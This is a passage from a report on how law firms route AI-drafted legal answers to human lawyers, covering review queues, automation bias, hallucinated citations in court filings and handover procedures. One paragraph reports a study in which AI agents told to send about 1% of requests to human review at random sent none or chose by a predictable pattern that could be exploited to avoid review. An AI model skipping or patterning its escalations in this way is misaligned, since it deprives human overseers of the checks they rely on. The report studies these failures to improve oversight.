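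The firm can instead start with the reviews that prevent the most harm per minute. The expected harm a review prevents is *k*(1 − *p* − *h*), where one unit of harm equals the cost of a 20-minute review. The invented figures below describe the 70 items, which need 1,400 minutes of review in total, while the lawyers have 1,080 minutes.

| Work | Items | Minutes each | *k* | *p* | *h* | Harm avoided per item | Per minute |
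|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing deadlines | 10 | 30 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 8.0 | 0.27 |
| Contract clauses | 20 | 15 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Letters | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Research memos | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.10 |

If the four kinds of work arrive evenly mixed, reviewing them in order of arrival avoids about 170 units of harm on the first day. Ranking by harm avoided per minute raises that to 187, and the lawyers review all ten deadlines. Ranking by lowest confidence avoids only 135. The lawyers spend the day on memos, letters and contracts and reach none of the deadlines, because the system's confidence on those was fairly high.

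Ranking by harm per minute leaves 11 memos over every day, and they are always the same kind of work. A memo for a hearing in three weeks eventually becomes urgent, but its place in the ranking doesn't change. Each item therefore needs a latest safe start date, which is the deadline minus the time needed to review the item and act on the review. Once an item reaches that date, it goes to the front of the queue whatever its score.

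Another response is to escalate less when the queue is long. Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that fixed thresholds work badly when both the workload and the staffing fluctuate. Their method sends a post to human moderators only if the expected loss from skipping the review exceeds the loss from delaying other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In the legal rule, the loss from delay is added to *c*. If each new item's delay to the others adds as much as one review, *c* rises from 1 to 2 and the threshold falls from 0.85 to 0.75.

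*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best policy for a language model backed by an expert who can review about 35 of every 100 questions. If the expert could take every question at once, the model in this setup would defer whenever its confidence was below 0.75. With the slower expert, that threshold never exceeds 0.69, even when no questions are waiting, and it falls as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the system has to release its answer however doubtful it is.

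That last step would be unacceptable for a legal deadline. With a lower threshold on busy days, a client could receive an answer on a busy Monday that the firm would have held back on a quieter Friday, for reasons unrelated to her case. The firm can also withhold the answer and tell her at once to find another lawyer, an option that the model of Saketos and colleagues leaves out.

Changing the order of reviews cannot fix a permanent shortfall. The 16 extra items take five hours and 20 minutes a day, so one more lawyer could review them. Cutting unnecessary reviews would also help. In the Utah pilot, physicians judged 31% of the clinical escalations overly cautious, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the same were true of this firm, about 48 of its 70 daily escalations would be necessary, which is within its capacity. But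 the firm could not remove all the unnecessary escalations without also losing some necessary ones, and the 31% figure comes from physicians who work for Doctronic.

### Matching the item to the lawyer

The value of *h* depends on the lawyer and the kind of question, as the unfamiliar bankruptcy point in *Mata* showed. The router therefore needs data on each reviewer's field, the courts where she may practise, her seniority and her free time.

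Sending each item to the best lawyer for it doesn't work when that is always the same person, because she can't take everything. Expected errors are lowest when she takes the items where her error rate is furthest below that of the lawyer who would otherwise do them. Suppose a partner and an associate each have time for one of two waiting items. The partner gets 2% of limitation questions and 4% of contract questions wrong, and the associate gets 20% and 6% wrong. If the partner takes the contract question because it arrived first, the expected number of errors is 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24. If she takes the limitation question, it is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08.

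Alves and colleagues solved this problem for a whole team. Their system estimates the probability that each person will get each case right, then looks for the assignments with the lowest expected cost that keep everyone within their workload limit. These limits are set when cases are assigned, so the firm doesn't have to retrain the system when someone is away. In tests on bank fraud alerts, with different teams of nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Real lawyers' strengths may be harder to predict.

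Earlier methods of learning those strengths required every expert to decide every training case, while this one needs only one decision per case, which is what a firm's files would contain. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns who is good at what during live work and stays within each person's capacity. But a lawyer who handles 40 limitation questions a year with a 5% error rate makes two mistakes, too few to rank her against a colleague who makes three. Most firms will do better with a table that a senior lawyer writes and keeps up to date.

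### Errors in the answers nobody reviews

A policy that escalates only doubtful answers gives reviewers only hard cases, which is tiring. Saketos and colleagues note that questions on which the model has low confidence may also take longer to review. If the average review time rose from 20 minutes to 25, the firm would have 43 review slots instead of 54.

The policy also hides confident errors, because the firm learns the right answer only for items that a lawyer reviews. A mistake in a released answer goes unnoticed until a client or an opponent finds it. Confident errors can be common. Saketos and colleagues had small models answer each medical exam question in a set 20 times. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

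If the first few reviews in a category happen to go well, the system may also overrate its accuracy there, stop escalating, and never collect the reviews that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues saw this happen when their system relied on simple averages. They now use a pessimistic estimate of accuracy for any category with few reviews. That helps at the start, but their method assumes the model's accuracy stays fixed, and an amendment to the law can make the model unreliable in a category where it has a long and excellent record.

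The firm should therefore also review a random share of the confident answers. Lykouris and Weng reserve a separate place in their queue for posts reviewed mainly to help the system learn, and allow only one such post at a time so that urgent work isn't crowded out. If the law firm set aside four of its 54 slots, it would check 20 confident answers a week. If an amendment had raised the error rate among released answers to 7%, a week's sample would have a 77% chance of containing at least one error. A few easy items would also vary the reviewers' day, though they would lengthen the queue.

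Litigation lawyers have long done something similar in discovery. After software sorts the documents, they sample the pile it marked irrelevant to find what it missed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that people have reviewed, to check the reviewers' decisions.

Garfield's founder, Philip Young, began by checking every document himself, which Law Gazette noted would not be viable if the business took off. He told Law360 that he expected to move to sampling concentrated on higher-risk work. This makes good use of scarce time, but a firm that samples only the work it considers risky can't discover that it has misjudged the risk. To avoid this, it could give every answer some chance of review. Suppose it checks 10 of 100 high-risk answers and 10 of 1,000 others, and finds one error in each sample. The best estimate is 10 errors among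 the high-risk answers and 100 among the others.

Young has since gone further, saying in Thomas's article that lawyers rarely need to adjust Garfield's output, so a human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". His conclusion follows from the escalation rule if *h* is higher than the system's own error rate. But lawyers may make few corrections because the drafts are good or because they have stopped looking closely, and a firm has to measure *h* to know which.

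Ordinary software should draw the random sample. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested models that were told to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. When the requests had no identifying numbers, four models sent none of 384 to review. When the requests had numbers, the models chose review 78 times in 2,304 answers, and every choice followed a pattern in the number, such as divisibility by 100. Anyone who knew the pattern and controlled the numbers could have avoided review.

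Setting the threshold for human review to fit staffing can leave cases that need review unexamined, as it did at U.S. Bank. The bank's software flagged transactions that might involve money laundering, and about 30 investigators reviewed them. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), by the US Treasury's financial crimes office, found that the bank capped the number of alerts so that it could employ fewer people. Staff sampled transactions just below the cut-off, and in one year half of those they reviewed had to be reported to the authorities. Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off, but in April 2012 the bank stopped the sampling instead. It later filed more than 2,000 late reports, covering transactions worth over $700 million, and FinCEN announced a penalty of $185 million.

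## What lawyers catch and miss when they review AI output

The safety of an escalated draft depends on whether the reviewing lawyer catches its errors. Rules on legal AI mostly assume that lawyers will, but few researchers have tested this.

### The duty to review

In 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its ethics guidance on generative AI. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), the opinion requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to check its output. How much they check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

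New York's court system adopted rules on AI, known as Part 161, in March 2026, and they took effect on 1 June. Part 161 permits the use of AI and includes a model rule, which binds only where a judge adopts it. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI for a filing, including a person without a lawyer, must review the filing carefully and independently make sure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A signature certifies that the review took place, and a court may penalise a signer who skipped it.

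The court can't tell from the signature whether the review was likely to find the errors. The model rule also names invented authorities, the easiest kind of error to find.

### Automation bias

A reviewer may miss an error because she trusts the tool. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes automation bias as the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions more than is justified. Researchers documented this bias in aviation long before language models existed.

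Some evidence comes from outside law. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes experiments modelled on drone warfare, in which people labelled images as civilians or enemy fighters and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. People's first answers were mostly right, but they usually changed their minds when the robot disagreed.

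The participants deferred to the AI even though they had formed their own views first, so forming a view before reading the tool's answer may not be enough to protect a lawyer. However, the participants had no sources to consult, and lawyers usually do.

Williams draws on research in cockpits, control rooms and clinics to propose measuring how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch wrong output. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and two lawyers review them all.

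| Reviewer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Checks carefully | 80 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 89% |

The lawyer who reads nothing has slightly higher overall accuracy than her colleague, even though she lets ten wrong answers through and her colleague lets through only one. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well lawyers review. The low correction rate that Garfield's founder reported is an equally poor measure of how well its lawyers review.

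Some errors would get past anyone, so a low catch rate does not prove automation bias. To isolate the bias, a researcher has to give the same items to people working without the tool, then look for errors that only the assisted group makes. People can also trust a tool too little. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that about half of the practitioners required to use risk scores in criminal justice complied only formally, and often decided against the score.

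### A test on default judgments

A Stanford-led team compared reviewers with and without a legal tool. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court to rule in its favor by default. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends as many as 30,000 such requests a year to its staff. Its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so an opponent is rarely there to point out a mistake.

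*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) began with an audit of 188 default judgments that the court had granted. By the audit's count, the court should have refused 4% of them (for example, because the creditor had sued too late), reduced the amount in 10% and required an amended filing in 32%. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, covered 100 judgments and put these figures at 4%, 4% and 37%.

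The team then built an assistant for court staff. It handles each requirement in four steps.

1. The software retrieves the pages of the case file that are most likely to matter.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. A text-matching program looks for each of these in the original file and discards any that it cannot find.
4. The model uses what is left to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the passages.

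In the experiment, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes. Each then reviewed 12 cases against a checklist of seven requirements, spending ten minutes on each case. Some students, chosen at random, had the assistant. Research assistants had already labelled every case three times, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
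|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%.

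Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that students working alone missed 22 of 89 defects and wrongly rejected 145 items that were in order, while students with the assistant missed 14 defects and wrongly rejected 77 items. That is 76 fewer errors, of which only eight were missed defects. Eleven of the reviewed cases had a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Students with the assistant rejected nine of these cases, and those without it rejected eight.

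About 7% of the assistant's recommendations were wrong, or roughly 100 in total. Students caught most of these mistakes, but Worledge and colleagues found some automation bias. For each requirement, students accepted a few wrong recommendations on items that students without the assistant had judged correctly.

Students also failed to follow good advice. They made 91 errors with the assistant. If they caught more than half of its mistakes, at least about 35 of those errors must have come from not following a correct recommendation. As a result, the students were only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, and on one requirement they were less accurate.

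These were good conditions for review. The students had an explicit checklist and more than twice as much time per case as court staff, though they were new to the work. They used the assistant for only a few hours. In the earlier version, Worledge and colleagues warn that weeks or months of use could lead people to rely on it too much or too little, and say they plan a year-long study at the court.

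### Warnings and incentives

The EU's AI Act tries to counter automation bias by requiring makers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the causes of this bias include motivation and the organisation of the work, which the maker does not control.

An experiment at Boston University gives another reason to doubt that knowing about AI's weaknesses is enough to make people check its work. According to Scientific American, the researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks. The warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to check them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the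 time limit had cut into their checking. A lawyer with a filing due that afternoon may also trust the AI already and have too little time to check its work.

Researchers at the Wharton School found that giving participants feedback on every item and paying them for correct answers also reduced their deference to faulty AI, but neither measure ended it. Lawyers have more at stake than a cash reward, yet some repeat the mistake even after being caught. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, after learning that he had cited an invented precedent, promised not to do so again and then, as one justice put it, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

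### The Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, had most of the safeguards that the rules recommend. Its lawyers had to complete two tracked training modules before using generative AI, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the firm told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check all AI-generated work independently before it went to a court or client. The firm also had a general process for reviewing citations, whether a person or AI had produced them.

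On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) links the company to a forced-labour scam operation in Cambodia. The liquidators were trying to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency for the victims and needed the court to recognise their appointment.

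Sullivan & Cromwell's motion contained invented cases and false quotations, and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Nobody at the firm noticed the errors, but the opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner did. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of them on Thursday 16 April, a week after the filing, and wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn that Saturday.

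Dietderich attached to his letter a list of roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. Some fixed wrong page references or volume numbers, and others removed quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. He admitted that the lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy, and that the firm's citation review had missed both the AI's errors and others that seemed to be human. The firm then re-read all its filings in the case, found more clerical errors but no more AI errors, and submitted a corrected motion. Dietderich phoned the opposing lawyers to thank them and apologise. Above the Law estimated that the liquidators lost a couple of weeks.

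The failed citation review is more revealing than the breach of the AI policy, because the review was supposed to catch errors even if nobody disclosed using AI. It also missed mistakes that lawyers seem to have made themselves, so trust in AI cannot fully explain the failure.

Above the Law proposes that a junior lawyer print out the cases and check every citation, and that a more senior lawyer then do the same. Suppose each of them catches 80% of the errors. If they work independently, only 4% of the errors get past both. But if the second lawyer relaxes because the first has already checked, and catches only 30% of the remaining errors, 14% get past both.

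The last reviewer may also have too little time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a brief filed in a Delaware federal court that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. A magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had violated rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

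### Procedure in place of evidence

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that legal institutions prescribe procedures for using AI because they lack evidence about its failures. To decide how closely to check a tool's output, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at her task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Williams analysed the rules, policies and reports on AI in New York's courts and found that they repeatedly call for such evidence but, because hardly any exists, rely on training, checklists and human review instead.

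The state bar's AI committee told lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security", even though it acknowledged that independent benchmarks were not available and questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they do not understand. A bar report on access to justice asks legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates, although few bodies are less equipped to do so. The court system has a list of approved AI tools for judges and staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task.

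Lawyers can run their own trials of a tool, and Opinion 512 allows them to check its output less if the results are good. But if a lawyer tries a tool on only 20 documents and finds no mistakes, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to similar work. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from many long ones. The lawyer's good experience with the summaries is little evidence that the arguments will be reliable.

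Williams gives the example of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which a federal court in Mississippi decided in June 2026. The law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing hallucinations. Williams thinks the policy failed because it required verification without specifying how much checking the tool and task needed. The court ordered the lawyer to attend courses on AI tools, but training is another of the procedures Williams criticises.

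This explanation only partly fits *Withers* and the Sullivan & Cromwell filing. Lawyers don't need an error rate to know that a cited case has to exist, and an instruction to verify everything is clear about how much to check. These lawyers broke a clear rule, and better evidence might not have stopped them.

Williams's argument is stronger for errors that a lawyer cannot settle with a lookup. A lawyer with two hours to review a brief has to divide that time among reading holdings, checking for amendments and searching for missing cases. She would divide it better if she knew where her tool usually fails.

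Williams also slightly overstates the gap when he writes that existing studies do not measure how detectable errors are. The default-judgment experiment measured detectability for one tool and one task. Liu and colleagues measured how often software catches each type of citation error, but did not test human reviewers.

Williams recognises good evidence in one area, software that sorts documents for discovery. US courts have accepted sampling results there for over a decade. A single brief can't be sampled in a comparable way, and one invented case in it can do serious damage. But a firm can still measure how well its reviewers catch errors across many briefs, for instance by planting known ones.

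### When checking takes as long as the work

Without test results, a lawyer has no basis for checking less, so she must check all of the AI's output or take a risk. The time that AI saves in drafting then goes into checking, and the net gain is often negligible. Williams calls this the "verification-value paradox", a term from another paper.

In general, a tool saves time only if

*g* + *v* < *T*

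where *T* is the time the task takes by hand, *g* the time to get a draft from the tool and *v* the time to verify it. Suppose a research memo takes five hours by hand. A tool drafts it in 15 minutes with 12 citations, and a lawyer needs ten minutes to open and read each authority. That makes two and a quarter hours, less than half the original time. But she has not yet looked for cases that the memo omits. If that search takes another two and a half hours, the total is four and three-quarter hours and the tool has saved her only 15 minutes.

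Williams lists five options for a lawyer when verification takes this much work: decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for the parts the lawyer can check, verify everything despite the work, or verify what is feasible and accept the remaining risk. The last option is tempting because, in the example, it saves more than half the time and the lawyer doesn't see the omissions.

*Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem from 18 lawyers who work on deals, compliance and contracts. These lawyers check facts about companies, such as who owns the shares, in official records. When an AI tool supplies a fact or a regulation, they trace it back to the original, which they said can take longer than verifying it by hand. One lawyer explained that false information from AI is often logically structured and seems well supported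 until a search finds no source for it. Subtle errors in otherwise coherent text could surface late, when they cost more to correct.

The lawyers gave their impressions in interviews, and nobody timed their work. Thirteen of the 18 had at most two years of experience, and more senior lawyers might check faster. Most found AI useful at an earlier stage, for search terms, checklists and first drafts. One said it pointed out contract risks he might have missed in a single reading.

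Defenders of these tools can reply that lawyers also make mistakes unaided. The Los Angeles court granted the defective judgments after manual review, and the students who worked alone were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. The lawyers in the Vals AI study also scored lower overall than the AI products. The paradox compares AI-assisted work with careful manual work, but much manual work is hurried.

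Quoted sources can also make verification much faster. Students in the default-judgment experiment saved 25.9% of their time, even counting the time they spent checking the assistant. They saved 30% or more on four requirements that involved searching many pages for specific facts. Finding the date of a last payment in a 55-page file is slow, but confirming it from a highlighted quotation takes seconds. The time saving on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, was 18% and not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues suggest using AI assistants for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one.

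Legal research fits this description only in part. A quotation lets a lawyer quickly confirm that a case supports a claim, but it doesn't shorten the search for cases the draft leaves out. The paradox is therefore a bigger problem for research memos than for reviews of a fixed file.

### Interfaces that help a reviewer

Every student with the assistant saw both its recommendations and the quotations, so the default-judgment experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the quotations. Worledge and colleagues included quotations because earlier research had found that people rely less on wrong advice when they can verify the evidence. In other studies they cite, explanations of how a model reached its answer made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

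Nielsen and colleagues tested two other kinds of help. They asked 206 law students about the facts and merits of three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint. Others saw the complaint with blue shading, darkest on the words that had most influenced the summary. The rest saw either both or neither. Shading cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and the two together saved less time than shading alone.

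The experiment does not show what happens when the AI is wrong. Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. In a random sample of 100 complaints, 58 summaries met that standard. If a summary misses the point of a complaint, the shading might draw readers to the wrong passages.

The method of shading also matters. Nielsen and colleagues describe a 2021 test by Norkute and colleagues in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints. Shading based on the weight the model gave each word cut the average review time from 148 seconds to 83. Shading the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. The employees said the weight-based shading made them trust the summaries more, which is helpful only if the summaries are accurate.

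Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype that, unlike these designs, shows a reviewer what a draft has left out. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before trial, and the transcript is often hundreds of pages long. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. The software then compares this list with an AI-written summary and marks each fact as present, partly present or missing.

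The prototype also checks whether the cited lines support each statement. One summary put the value of a "life insurance policy" at $10 million. The transcript supports the amount but doesn't specify life insurance, so the software marks the citation as insufficient. The lawyer sees the relevant lines beside the summary and decides what to change.

A list of missing facts lets the reviewer check for omissions without reading the whole transcript. This works because the transcript contains everything the summary could leave out. For a legal memo, the same method would find a missing case only if someone had already collected the relevant ones. The list can also be incomplete because a language model writes it, and the reviewer gets no warning if the model overlooks a fact that the summary omits. Farzi and colleagues presented the prototype as a demonstration and did not test whether it makes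 lawyers faster or more accurate.

The lawyers whom Han and colleagues interviewed wanted AI tools to give a source for every fact, such as a dated screenshot of the official company register. One also wanted a reliability mark, such as "credibility 99%" for information from an official website, so she would know where to concentrate. Han and colleagues did not test either idea.

Labeling sources with their dates carries little risk. Reliability marks are more dangerous, because a reviewer will spend the least time on the items with the highest marks. If the marks come from the model's own confidence, they could lead her to miss the worst errors, since chatbots often state high confidence in wrong answers. Marks based on the type of source can also mislead. The three-year limit in the shop owner's case came from a genuine statute, so it would have earned a high mark.

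## Handing a matter back to a person

In a handover, the system's draft has failed and a lawyer has to finish the matter herself, rather than correct a nearly finished draft as she would in a review. She often has little time and no knowledge of how the matter began. Facts get lost at this point, so the firm should decide in advance what form the handover will take.

### The handover record

The software first stops the answer from reaching the client or any other document, and saves it with the question, the retrieved passages, their versions and the name of the model. Running the question again later can't replace this record, because the model may produce a different answer and the database may have changed.

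The software then sends the matter to one named lawyer, because a message to "the litigation team" can sit unread while each member assumes a colleague has taken it. The lawyer has to accept the matter, and if she doesn't within, say, an hour, it goes to a deputy. A duty lawyer is responsible until one of them accepts.

That lawyer needs a record she can read in a few minutes. For the shop owner's claim against the builder, the record might contain the following.

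| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Named lawyer, time of acceptance, named deputy |
| Question | Can the owner still sue the builder, and until when? |
| Facts | Date of the damage, in the client's own words; no document confirms it |
| Sources | The old section (three years), the new section (two years) and the amending act |
| Failed check | A later act replaced the section that the system retrieved |
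| Time left | Until Friday of next week if the limit is two years |
| Already done | The client expects a call today; nobody has contacted the builder |
| Not verified | Whether the new limit covers this damage; whether anything paused the period; whether the owner or her landlord holds the claim |

Each fact in the handover needs its source, because a model's summary can turn an owner's "I think it was the 14th" into "the damage occurred on the 14th". The whole timetable depends on that date. If the damage happened ten days earlier than the owner remembers, a two-year deadline that seems nine days away passed yesterday.

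Firms are most likely to leave out the last row. If nobody has checked whether something paused the limitation period, the record should show "not checked", because a lawyer in a hurry may take a blank to mean "no problem".

### Whether to show the rejected answer

The system could also give the lawyer the answer it withheld. This might save her time, since part of the answer may be right. It might also anchor her, meaning she starts from its conclusion and adjusts too little.

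*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Bad advice from a model also misled physicians trained in AI. In law, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers, especially junior ones, often struggle to understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them.

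The students who reviewed default judgments did better with an assistant, but about 93% of its recommendations were right. Rejected answers are wrong more often, because a check or a low score has already picked them out. Suppose a lawyer gets 5% of questions wrong working alone, 3% after seeing a correct answer, and 15% after seeing a wrong one. Her error rate would be 3.8% if 93% of the answers she saw were right, but 9% if only half were. With these invented figures, showing her the answers increases her error rate once more than one in six is wrong.

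A firm can get most of the benefit by giving the lawyer the sources and the failed check, but withholding the system's conclusion until she has written down her own. A note that a later act replaced the section, for example, shows her where to look, and she can confirm it in minutes. If her conclusion differs from the system's, she looks again at the point where the two differ. Sánchez also favours forming a view before consulting the system, but offers this as an untested proposal. In the drone experiments, people often gave up a correct first answer, so the lawyer should change hers only if a source supports the change.

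There is one clear exception. If the client has already seen the answer, the lawyer has to see it before she calls.

### Counting back from the deadline

The owner asks her question on a Wednesday, and the two-year period ends on Friday of the following week. That leaves seven working days after the day of the question. The firm can plan backwards from the last one:

latest handover = deadline − (waiting + research + instructions + drafting + filing + reserve)

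| Stage | Working days | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a lawyer | 1 | Friday |
| Fresh research on the limit | 1 | Monday |
| The client's instructions and documents | 1 | Tuesday |
| Drafting the claim | 1 | Wednesday |
| Filing | 1 | Thursday |
| Reserve | 1 | Friday, the last day |

The stages take six of the seven days, so the record has to be in a lawyer's queue by Thursday evening, the day after the owner asked. Detection has to happen within that same day and a half. An amendment check that runs with every answer or every night fits easily. A weekly check on Monday mornings would find the problem a working day too late, so the firm would have to give up either the queue or the reserve.

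The plan reserves time because a court may reject a filing over a wrong fee or a missing form. The lawyer also has to know which steps meet the deadline. In many courts, filing the claim is enough, but some also require the claimant to deliver it to the other side within a set time. Until the research is finished, the plan has to assume the earlier of the two possible deadlines.

The waiting time should account for slower cases rather than the average. If most items wait one day but one in ten waits three, a plan that assumes one day will fail some clients. With a three-day wait, the formula puts the latest handover time before the owner asked her question, so her question has to skip the queue.

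If the firm gives up its reserve, a lawyer who starts at once can take the matter as late as Tuesday morning and still file on Friday. After that, only emergency measures are left. She could file a bare claim and amend it later, if the court allows it. She could also ask the builder to agree in writing not to rely on the time limit while the two sides talk, but the builder has little reason to agree.

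Referring the owner to another firm takes longer than keeping her, because the new firm has to check for conflicts of interest and take her on as a client. If that adds one day, the original firm has to refer her on the Wednesday itself. It therefore needs to know at the outset whether any of its own lawyers can do the work. If it finds out only after no lawyer in the queue has taken the matter, a referral may be too late to help her.

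### Levels of reduced service

Between a full answer and none, a firm can offer several lesser services.

| Level | When it applies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sources without analysis | The database is sound but the model is down or its reasoning doubtful | A lay reader applies the wrong version |
| Approved templates | The question is common and a lawyer has already written the answer | The template itself goes out of date |
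| Human work only | A deadline is running, or the database is in doubt | More work arrives than the lawyers can do |
| Referral elsewhere | No competent lawyer is free before the latest safe start | The client arrives too late |

The right level of fallback depends on who is asking. A lawyer can work from the old and new versions of a limitation section without any analysis. A shop owner given the same text may read the old version and wrongly think she has plenty of time. She is better off with a template message that gives no date, says a deadline may be close, and names the person who will call her.

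Templates need the same care as statutes in the database. Each should carry the date a lawyer last checked it, and the software should withdraw it when the law it describes is amended.

The main danger in a vendor outage is that lawyers receive far more questions than they can answer. Suppose a firm's three reviewing lawyers have 18 hours a day between them, and its system normally releases 300 answers a day and escalates another 70. If the model goes down, all 370 questions go to the lawyers, who can answer only 18 at an hour each. They should choose the questions they must start soonest to meet the deadlines, and send everyone else a template message saying when to expect a reply. This works only if the list of current deadlines, the templates and the clients' telephone numbers are stored outside the product that has failed.

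If the firm switches to another vendor's model, a lawyer should review the new model's output until the firm has tested it. The release threshold was based on the old model's record, and the new model may report 95% confidence in answers that are right far less often. The same applies when a vendor withdraws a model for good, although the firm then usually has some warning and can test the successor while the old model still runs. Some products switch models without telling the user, which is another reason to record the model's name with each answer.

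### Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to recover debts, has been licensed since 14 March 2025, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA)'s *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. When the SRA announced the decision, it said the system is not allowed to propose case law and takes no step until the client approves it. It also said that named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and that the firm must carry insurance.

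The work is narrow enough for fixed rules to run most of it. Legal Futures reported that a user uploads an unpaid invoice, and the system checks whether the claim is still within the time limit and whether public records suggest that the debtor can pay. It then offers a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The founder, Philip Young, told Thomas that a rule-based program controls the overall process, including the language model. In April 2026 a lawyer was still checking the documents the language model wrote before they went out, although Young had planned to move to checking only a sample.

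Garfield also hands work to people outside the firm. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* describes its first trial, on 14 May 2026, in which a freelancer claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees. Garfield prepared the letters, court papers, witness statements and trial bundle. Shortly before the hearing, it instructed a junior barrister, who argued the case for three hours and won. The client paid Garfield about £400.

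This kind of handover is easier in English litigation than in most settings. Barristers are used to taking over a case late, and the trial bundle is a ready-made record with the documents in a standard order. The transfer was also planned. The case shows that the ordinary route to a human advocate works, but Garfield's system hadn't failed, so nobody had to work out what it had got wrong.

### The Alaska courts' assistant

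Alaska's courts run a chatbot for probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. They had hoped it would do what staff do for callers to the family law helpline. According to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026), the project was planned for three months but took more than 15. Stacey Marz, who runs the court system's administration, said the team gave up the original goal because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

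In one early mistake, the chatbot was asked where to get legal help and suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, which has no law school. A grieving relative whom the software couldn't help would have gone looking for a school that doesn't exist. Referral names and telephone numbers should therefore come from a list that a person maintains, never from a model.
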